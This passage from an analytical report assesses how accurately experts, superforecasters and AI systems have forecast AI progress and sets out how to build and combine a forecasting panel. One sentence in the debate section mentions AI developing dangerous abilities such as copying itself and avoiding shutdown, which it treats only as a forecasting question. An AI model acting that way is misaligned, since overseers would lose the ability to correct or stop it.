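About four people succeeded in the group with AI and about five in the other. A trial this small could have missed a modest benefit from AI, but if the true success rate with AI had been 27%, as few as four successes would have been extremely unlikely.

The virologists were furthest off, even about the group that had no AI, so their error was partly about people rather than AI. They may have forgotten how difficult their own techniques are for a beginner. The differences between the groups of forecasters are uncertain. Parry and colleagues compared forecasts about the AI group and found a p-value of 0.065 for the virologists against everyone else and 0.239 for the superforecasters against all the experts. Of the 15 respondents who forecast most accurately across 12 questions about the trial, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists.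 If accuracy had nothing to do with group, there would be about a 1.5% chance of no virologists being among them, though the choice of 15 was arbitrary.

In the two biology studies, biologists underestimated AI on a written test and virologists overestimated it at the laboratory bench, so specialists probably don't underestimate AI consistently. Both groups had to judge how AI would perform in unfamiliar conditions, and their experience of doing the work themselves was a poor guide. Neither study reports accuracy by years of experience.

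After respondents learned the result, their median forecast for the AI group was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Both forecasts are close to the 2025 figure. Many of the low benchmark forecasts had likewise stayed close to past scores, and repeating the trial would show whether that is a mistake here too.

### Unreleased work inside companies

In autumn 2026 METR used unusual access to Anthropic to investigate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times as fast. It guessed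 that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up.

This surprised some of the best-informed outsiders. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which models AI progress full time, so they were probably surprised more because they lacked access than because they lacked expertise.

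Part of the gap may come from distrust of insiders. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) drew on an internal survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that AI sped up their coding about fourfold. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three, used a figure of two, partly because employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. This caution was sensible, but METR's findings suggest that it may have been excessive. In November, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a 12-fold speed-up of their work. Separately, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculated that AI might have to speed up researchers' work about tenfold to double the overall pace of progress, because progress also depends on computing power and new ideas become harder to find. The calculation uses a very simple model, and Cotra considers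 the figure very uncertain.

Others think forecasters have now reacted too strongly. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that more computing power for experiments probably explains some of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli adds that faster AI research does not show that AI will soon match top experts in other fields, where data may be harder to collect. Readers can't check the claim about computing power because most of the evidence has been removed. Forecasters who rely on inside information also depend on the people who decide how much of it to release.

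### Company leaders' dated predictions

The heads of AI companies see unreleased results, but they also profit when investors expect fast progress. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers saw the leaders' predictions of human-level AI as marketing, and noted that these predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars in spending. Todd nevertheless thinks the leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

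Their record on specific dates is worse than that suggests. AI Forecast Ledger marks three prominent predictions for 2025 as missed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce, and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, that AI would be smarter than any human. Musk's prediction was far from true by any ordinary reading, but whether Altman's missed depends on what counts as joining the workforce, since programmers were already using AI agents in 2025.

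Other statements cannot be scored. Amodei said that human-level AI "could come as early as 2026", according to Fortune. The statement includes no probability, so it would hardly count against it if no such system existed at the end of 2026.

Todd's more favourable verdict allows an event to take up to three times as long as predicted. This is generous, but the median LEAP expert would need an even larger allowance on FrontierMath, having expected AI to take about 65 months to pass a score that it passed in about 14. The comparison favours the leaders somewhat because it uses one of the experts' worst misses, but it shows how a group can miss most of its deadlines and still be closer to the true pace than a more cautious group.

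A fixed list of predictions gives a less dramatic picture than a collection of famous ones. The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades the previous year's. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. The forecasts have no stated probabilities, so these figures can't show calibration, and the report's own staff do the grading. However, nobody selected the forecasts afterwards for being attention-grabbing.

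### The record of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes a future in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. It includes many figures and dates, so it is easier to check than most leaders' remarks. Its authors' organisation, the AI Futures Project, graded the early part in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). The authors have a stake in the result, since their reputations and their case for slowing AI development depend partly on whether the scenario looks realistic.

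| Prediction | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-Bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18bn | About $20bn |
| Leading company worth $500bn | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The predicted rise on SWE-Bench was 13 points from a starting score of 72%, but the best score rose by only 2.5 points. The revenue prediction was only slightly too low, and AI Digest's respondents were off by much more.

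The AI Futures Project concluded that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. That figure depends on giving equal weight to categories such as benchmarks, revenue and computing power. A plain average of the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, mainly because seven of them concern computing power, which grew roughly as predicted. On METR's time horizon, progress ran at 66% of the pace shown in the scenario's original chart, which contained an error, but at 104% of the pace that the authors' model should have produced.

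The range of 70% to 90% that Todd cites comes from a second grading in August 2026, in which the AI Futures Project dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-Bench, and some older ones about computing power. The rise from 65% is partly a result of grading a different list, though there was a case for removing outdated predictions. The difference affects the forecast a good deal. The project estimates that 75% of the scenario's pace would bring AI able to replace a company's programmers in mid-2027, while 60% would delay it until early 2028.

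Todd also notes that *AI 2027* showed the course of events its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. Eli Lifland's own median for an AI that surpasses the best programmers was 2030, but the scenario had it in 2027. Grading the scenario as a median forecast therefore makes its authors look more over-optimistic than they were.

Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast dates later during 2025, when progress fell behind the scenario, and much earlier in November 2026, after METR's findings. They now calculate that AI's contribution to the speed of research is five months ahead of the scenario. If they are right, the scenario predicted this contribution too late, although a few months earlier it had seemed to predict it too early.

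Specialists' clearest recent errors concern governments and the public. The scenario described China merging its leading AI projects by mid-2026, but the AI Futures Project found no sign that this had happened. It rated its prediction about how prominent AI would be in public opinion as its biggest error. AI Digest's respondents also overestimated public concern. Expertise in AI seems to have helped these forecasters less in predicting how people would respond to it.

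## Choosing and combining a forecasting panel

No group of forecasters has been reliably right about AI, so anyone who needs forecasts will usually want a panel with several kinds of people. Averaging their answers can cancel some of their errors. How much it cancels depends on how accurate the members are and how often they make the same mistake.

### When errors cancel

Suppose n people make forecasts x₁ to xₙ, their average is x̄, and the result is y. Then

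(x̄ − y)² = average of (xᵢ − y)² − average of (xᵢ − x̄)²

The squared error of the crowd's average forecast equals the members' average squared error minus the spread of their forecasts. The spread cannot be negative, so the crowd's squared error is never larger than its members' average. Suppose three people forecast benchmark scores of 40, 50 and 60, and the result is 80. The table shows how adding different fourth members would change the crowd's error.

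| Forecasts | Crowd's average | Members' average squared error | Spread | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 50, 60 | 50 | 967 | 67 | 900 |
| 40, 50, 60, 65 | 53.75 | 781 | 92 | 689 |
| 40, 50, 60, 80 | 57.5 | 725 | 219 | 506 |
| 40, 50, 60, 90 | 60 | 750 | 350 | 400 |

A fourth person who forecasts 90 helps more than one who forecasts exactly 80, because an error in the opposite direction offsets the others' errors. But nobody knows in advance which direction will help. If the result had been 50, the first three forecasts would have averaged exactly 50, and adding 90 would have raised the crowd's squared error from 0 to 100. An organiser therefore needs reason to think that a dissenting member knows something the others don't.

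The identity applies to averages. The median would have moved only from 50 to 55 when the person who said 90 joined, leaving a squared error of 625.

### The limit set by shared errors

A larger panel helps less when its members tend to be wrong together. If each person's error has variance s², and the errors of any two people have a correlation of r, the variance of the panel's average error is

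s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Adding panelists shrinks the second term but not the first. The table shows the share of one person's error variance that remains after averaging.

| Correlation between errors | 3 people | 10 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 28% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 55% | 50.5% |
| 0.77 | 85% | 79% | 77% |

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people's errors as typical of human crowds. At a correlation of 0.2, a crowd of any size would do no better than five people whose errors were independent.

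The formula also leaves out any error that the panel's members share. If they expect scores 20 points too low on average, that adds 400 to the expected squared error, no matter how many people join. On AI benchmarks, this shared error has often been the larger problem.

In the 2022 tournament (XPT), for example, averaging the experts' 21.4% and the superforecasters' 9.3% for the MATH result gives 15.4%, which is worse than the experts' figure alone. The Brier scores, where lower is better, would be 0.62 for the experts, 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.72 for the average. The averaged forecast scores only 0.004 better than the mean of the two groups' scores, because both groups erred in the same direction. Averaging would also have been worse than using the experts alone on the other three AI results.

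However, an organiser in 2022 did not know that the experts would do better. The experts were further off on the cost of green hydrogen, and averaging the two groups' forecasts would have been more accurate than using the experts' forecast alone. Averaging protects against choosing the wrong group, but it does little to correct a mistake that both groups make.

### Averages, medians and log-odds

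Suppose five panel members give chances of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60% that AI will pass a difficult threshold this year. Common ways of combining these forecasts give very different answers.

| Rule | Combined forecast | Brier score if AI passes | Brier score if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 19.4% | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| Median | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Average of log-odds | 11.9% | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| Average of log-odds, multiplied by 1.5 | 4.7% | 0.91 | Below 0.01 |

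The median would stay at 10% if the boldest person said 95% instead of 60%. This protects the panel from careless answers, but it can also hide the views of a well-informed minority. Averaging log-odds gives more influence to people who are nearly certain. If the most doubtful member said 0.1% instead of 2%, the combined forecast would fall from 11.9% to 6.9%. If that person said 0%, the combined forecast would be 0%, whatever the others thought. A panel that uses this rule should therefore set a minimum for each person's forecast, such as 1%.

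*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes averaging log-odds and then extremising the result as a state-of-the-art method. The result is extremised because each person may hold a different piece of the evidence. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives the example of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Someone who sees one flip land heads should put the chance of heads on the next flip at two-thirds. If two people each see a different flip land heads, both will say two-thirds, but their combined evidence is two heads, which implies three-quarters. If they both saw the same flip, two-thirds is already right.

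Members of an AI panel mostly read the same papers and company announcements, so their evidence probably overlaps a great deal, which is a reason to extremise little. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) supports this with results from the Good Judgment Project, where extremising generally improved the averaged forecasts but teams of superforecasters often needed little or none. Forecasters who rated their own expertise highly also needed less extremising.

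*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) proves, for one way of averaging and under its model of how people share information, that pushing the average forecast slightly towards 0% or 100% is more likely to help than to harm. But flawed scoring may explain some of this adjustment's success in tournaments. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) argues that the scoring rule in the IARPA tournament was not proper, so extreme forecasts could earn better scores than honest ones. The Good Judgment Project would still have won even if this flaw had given it an unearned advantage of 10% to 20%.

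Extremising is riskier for capability jumps because the result depends on the starting point. In the coin example, the correction moves a forecast away from what people believed before they saw any evidence, which was 50%. Suppose past trends imply a 10% chance of a jump, and new evidence leads every panel member to say 20%. Multiplying the change in log-odds from 10% to 20% by 1.5 gives 27%. The usual method, which moves forecasts away from 50%, gives 11% with the same multiplier, removing nearly all of the update. Until a panel has tested the correction on AI questions, a median or a plain average is safer.

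### Weights based on past accuracy

Giving more weight to people with better records often fails to improve a combined forecast. Economists and statisticians call this the "forecast combination puzzle". *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that simple averages have repeatedly beaten more sophisticated weighted averages. A leading explanation is that organisers have to estimate the weights from limited data, and their errors reduce accuracy more than the right weights would improve it.

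A short forecasting record can be misleading. Suppose two forecasters are equally good, with independent and normally distributed errors. After five settled questions, there is a 46% chance that one will have an average squared error at least twice the other's. After 50 questions, the chance is below 2%.

If the organiser responds to the short record of five results by giving one person two-thirds of the weight, the combined forecast's error variance will be about 11% higher than with equal weights. Keeping only the apparent winner is a much larger gamble, because it will double the variance.

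The danger is greater in AI forecasting because benchmark results tend to move together, so a record of ten questions may contain only three or four independent tests.

*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) notes that sudden changes in the process being forecast can also make weights unstable. A forecaster who extended the slower trend before 2024 could have built up a good record, and weights based on that record would have given this person the most influence just as the trend stopped working.

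Past accuracy is more useful for choosing members when it is measured on many settled questions. In its spring 2026 contest between people and AI forecasting bots, Metaculus ranked the bots on about 200 questions, then tested teams of them on 99 others. The best single bot scored 4.5 points below a team of professional forecasters, while teams of two to ten bots scored about two points below. Choosing bots with good long records and weighting them equally gave most of the benefit. Few people, however, have a record that long on AI benchmarks.

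### Cooke's method

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method for weighting panel members who have no forecasting record. The organiser asks each expert test questions whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know, and the experts answer with ranges. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) explains that each expert's weight depends on two scores, one for calibration and one that rewards narrow ranges because they are more informative. The organiser multiplies the two scores. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) adds that experts who score below a threshold get no weight.

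The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would match the expected pattern at least this badly by chance. Suppose two experts each give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for ten questions. For the first expert, five results fall between the 5th percentile and the median, four between the median and the 95th percentile, and one above the 95th, which gives a score of 0.68. For the second, the counts in those ranges are two, four and four, which gives 0.006. The first expert gets more than 100 times the second's weight before the organiser considers how narrow their ranges are.

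Such a large penalty makes sense if the ten results are independent. But if one unexpectedly strong AI model caused all four of the second expert's misses, the method counts one mistake four times and almost removes the expert from the panel.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports a comparison by Cooke and Louis Goossens of Cooke's weights, equal weights and the single best expert in 45 studies. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 studies and beat both alternatives in 27. But Cooke and Goossens judged the results using the same formula and test questions that set the weights, which favoured Cooke's method.

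They also ran one of the few experiments that separate experts by experience. On technical questions, teachers at a technical training institution were better calibrated than its students and gave more informative ranges. The teachers presumably had more knowledge as well as more years of experience, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of tenure. It also did not involve a field whose methods were changing as quickly as AI's.

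*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* cites Bolger and Rowe, who argue that ten test questions are too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated. They estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Suitable questions about AI are also hard to find, because specialists remember past benchmark results. An organiser could use a laboratory's unpublished scores, but there are unlikely to be hundreds of those.

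Cooke's method seems most helpful when some panel members forecast very poorly. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied it to groups of language models. Equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong, but Cooke's weights had a clearer advantage when some were unreliable. For a panel of carefully chosen people, a few test questions may be enough to catch someone who misunderstands percentiles, but not to rank the rest.

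### Whether debate helps

Discussion could improve forecasts by spreading information, but it could also make people's errors more alike. Spiro cites research in which seeing other people's forecasts made a crowd's predictions less diverse and sometimes less accurate. Collecting private forecasts before any discussion, as the XPT did, avoids the problem and lets the organiser measure whether discussion helped.

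Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites randomised trials from the Good Judgment Project in which teams consistently outperformed individuals. The questions in that tournament resolved soon enough for teams to learn from the results. The evidence from long-range questions about AI is much less encouraging.

Four months of paid discussion in the XPT hardly changed either side's views on long-run risks. Karger and colleagues suggest participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they had little fear that results would embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI took extreme positions only on the distant future, and they overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

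In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller, more intensive project with 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about it. Over eight weeks they read background material, held video calls and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned expert spent 31.

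The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the changes were not due to arguments they had heard during the project. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement.

The two groups also agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, and the median concerned expert gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

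One of the best questions the groups found was whether METR or a similar organisation would report that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Progress in many ordinary AI abilities would matter even less. So a panel that comes to agree about benchmarks may still disagree about catastrophe.

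The project also shows why a single combined figure can mislead. A plain average of the final medians, 0.12% and 20%, is about 10%, while averaging their log-odds gives 1.7%. The choice of formula changes the answer sixfold, and neither figure reflects either group's view.

### AI systems as panel members

AI forecasters became serious candidates for panels in 2026. They are usually language models with added software that searches for news, breaks a question into parts and combines several forecasts. They are cheap enough to run that their forecasts can be updated every day.

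In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. ForecastBench, the institute's continuing test of AI forecasters, takes questions from prediction platforms and from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. On the platform questions, a system from Cassi AI ranked slightly above the superforecasters' median, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41).

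Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected that the institute had last collected human forecasts in 2024. The comparison uses a statistical adjustment to connect those forecasts with newer questions, and the institute agrees that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment also complained that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

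Good Judgment also argues that nobody has established whether the leading systems just repeat market prices. In an earlier ForecastBench analysis, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices that the researchers had shown it. This objection matters more for panels than the previous one, because a system that repeats a market price can score well without adding anything to a panel that already looks at the market.

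Metaculus's contests avoid the problem of old human forecasts, because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season and the bots cannot see the people's answers. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters led a team of ten bots by 1.25 points per question in spring 2026, down from 20 points a year earlier. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point gap means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability, in relative terms, than the professionals did, and a 1.25-point gap means about 1% less. The professionals' lead in the summer contest was 0.26 points. Neither that lead nor the spring 2026 lead was statistically significant, though the best four individuals that summer were all human.

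AI systems have also risen in public forecasting contests. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, people took the first two places in the spring Metaculus Cup, and a system from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup on 20 August. De Neufville works with Preseen, but a year earlier wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

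Several AI systems may add much less to a panel than the same number of people. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 settled Metaculus questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training hardly changed the correlation. With errors this correlated, averaging the three models' forecasts removes only 15% of the error variance, about as much as averaging forecasts from 1.2 independent forecasters.

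The correlation does not prove that the models share a bias, because some of the 0.77 reflects events that nobody could have predicted. Spiro measured each error as the stated probability minus the outcome, so two perfect forecasters who always gave the same correct probabilities would have identical errors and a correlation of 1. But all three models gave "yes" too high a probability on average, by between 7 and 14 percentage points, which is a shared bias. These models are old, and newer systems with different research tools may err more independently. The maker of the highest-placed open-source bot in Metaculus's spring contest included xAI's Grok partly because its forecasts had a low correlation with the other models' forecasts.

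People who consult the same AI model could also become less independent of each other. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than would be expected from their movement towards the truth. The study could easily have missed a small effect, and more people use these models now.

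### Whether anyone has tested them on AI progress

None of these contests scores forecasts of AI benchmarks separately. ForecastBench's data questions draw on sources about armed conflict, economics, share prices and Wikipedia. Metaculus included questions about AI, but Wilson's spring analysis breaks down the results by type of question, not subject. Its AI-related examples concern companies, such as whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public. A system could forecast such events very well and still miss a jump in AI mathematics scores.

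The little direct evidence is discouraging. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, but OpenAI published a solution to one in September. One event proves little about calibration, but the AI forecasters did not correct the human error in this case.

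Some systems may have instructions that make the problem worse. Metaculus gives its bots a standard prompt telling them to favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice for most questions about elections or treaties, but on a benchmark whose score has just doubled, it could lead the bots to forecast too low, as people did in 2021 and 2022.

AI systems are still worth adding as an experiment, because an organiser can ask them hundreds of questions at little cost and quickly build a record of their accuracy. The organiser could report their forecasts separately and at first give them the combined weight of one or two people.

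### Panel designs that the evidence supports

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), treats the best mixture of generalists and specialists as an open question. Later results have not settled it, and no study has compared panels with different mixtures of veterans and newer entrants. The main reason to combine the two is that they may make different mistakes.

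Suppose the errors of two people with similar careers have a correlation of 0.5, while those of a veteran and a newer entrant have a correlation of 0.2. Averaging the forecasts of ten veterans leaves 55% of one person's error variance, and averaging 100 leaves 50.5%. Averaging five veterans and five newer entrants leaves 40%. The mixed group would still beat the ten veterans unless the newer entrants' typical error was more than a third larger than the veterans'. These correlations are invented, because nobody seems to have measured them among AI researchers. If everyone learns from the same few sources, mixing veterans and newer entrants may help very little.

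A reasonable panel might have ten veterans who still follow current methods, ten newer entrants and ten superforecasters. The organiser would record each member's exact years in AI rather than group everyone with 0 to 10 years together. Members would forecast privately, discuss the question, and then revise their forecasts if they wished. The organiser would publish each group's median and range beside the overall median, so that readers could see any disagreement between groups.

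Separate reporting would also show, though slowly, whether tenure matters. If two groups' Brier scores differed by 0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions, an organiser would need nearly 90 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 20 such questions a year, that would take more than four years. Until then, giving the groups equal weight is easier to defend than giving more weight to whichever led on the first few benchmarks.

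Every question should also have a mechanical forecast based on the trend in log-odds. The Forecasting Research Institute found that even the XPT's median forecast did not beat a simple trend across all subjects. A panel that can't beat a simple trend over time adds little. Because a trend forecast depends on how much history it uses, the organiser should publish one forecast based on the past year and another based on a longer period, and fix both before seeing the panel's answers.

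Forecasts about AI also go out of date quickly. AI Digest's FrontierMath forecasts jumped when OpenAI announced o3, and after such a change an average of old and new answers may not match anyone's current view. A panel could update its forecasts every month and again within a week of any result that breaks a benchmark record. Each question should state the current best score, who measured it and when. Short surveys would help keep panelists, since about half of the experts dropped out of the XPT.

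For outcomes decades away, Karger and colleagues recommend asking about groups of early warning signs. Each sign should be closely related to the distant outcome but not to the other signs, so that one event does not determine them all. Three mathematics benchmarks would be a poor set. It would be more informative to combine one benchmark with a measure of how much AI speeds up research inside companies and a laboratory trial with beginners, because a single new model would be less likely to determine all three results.
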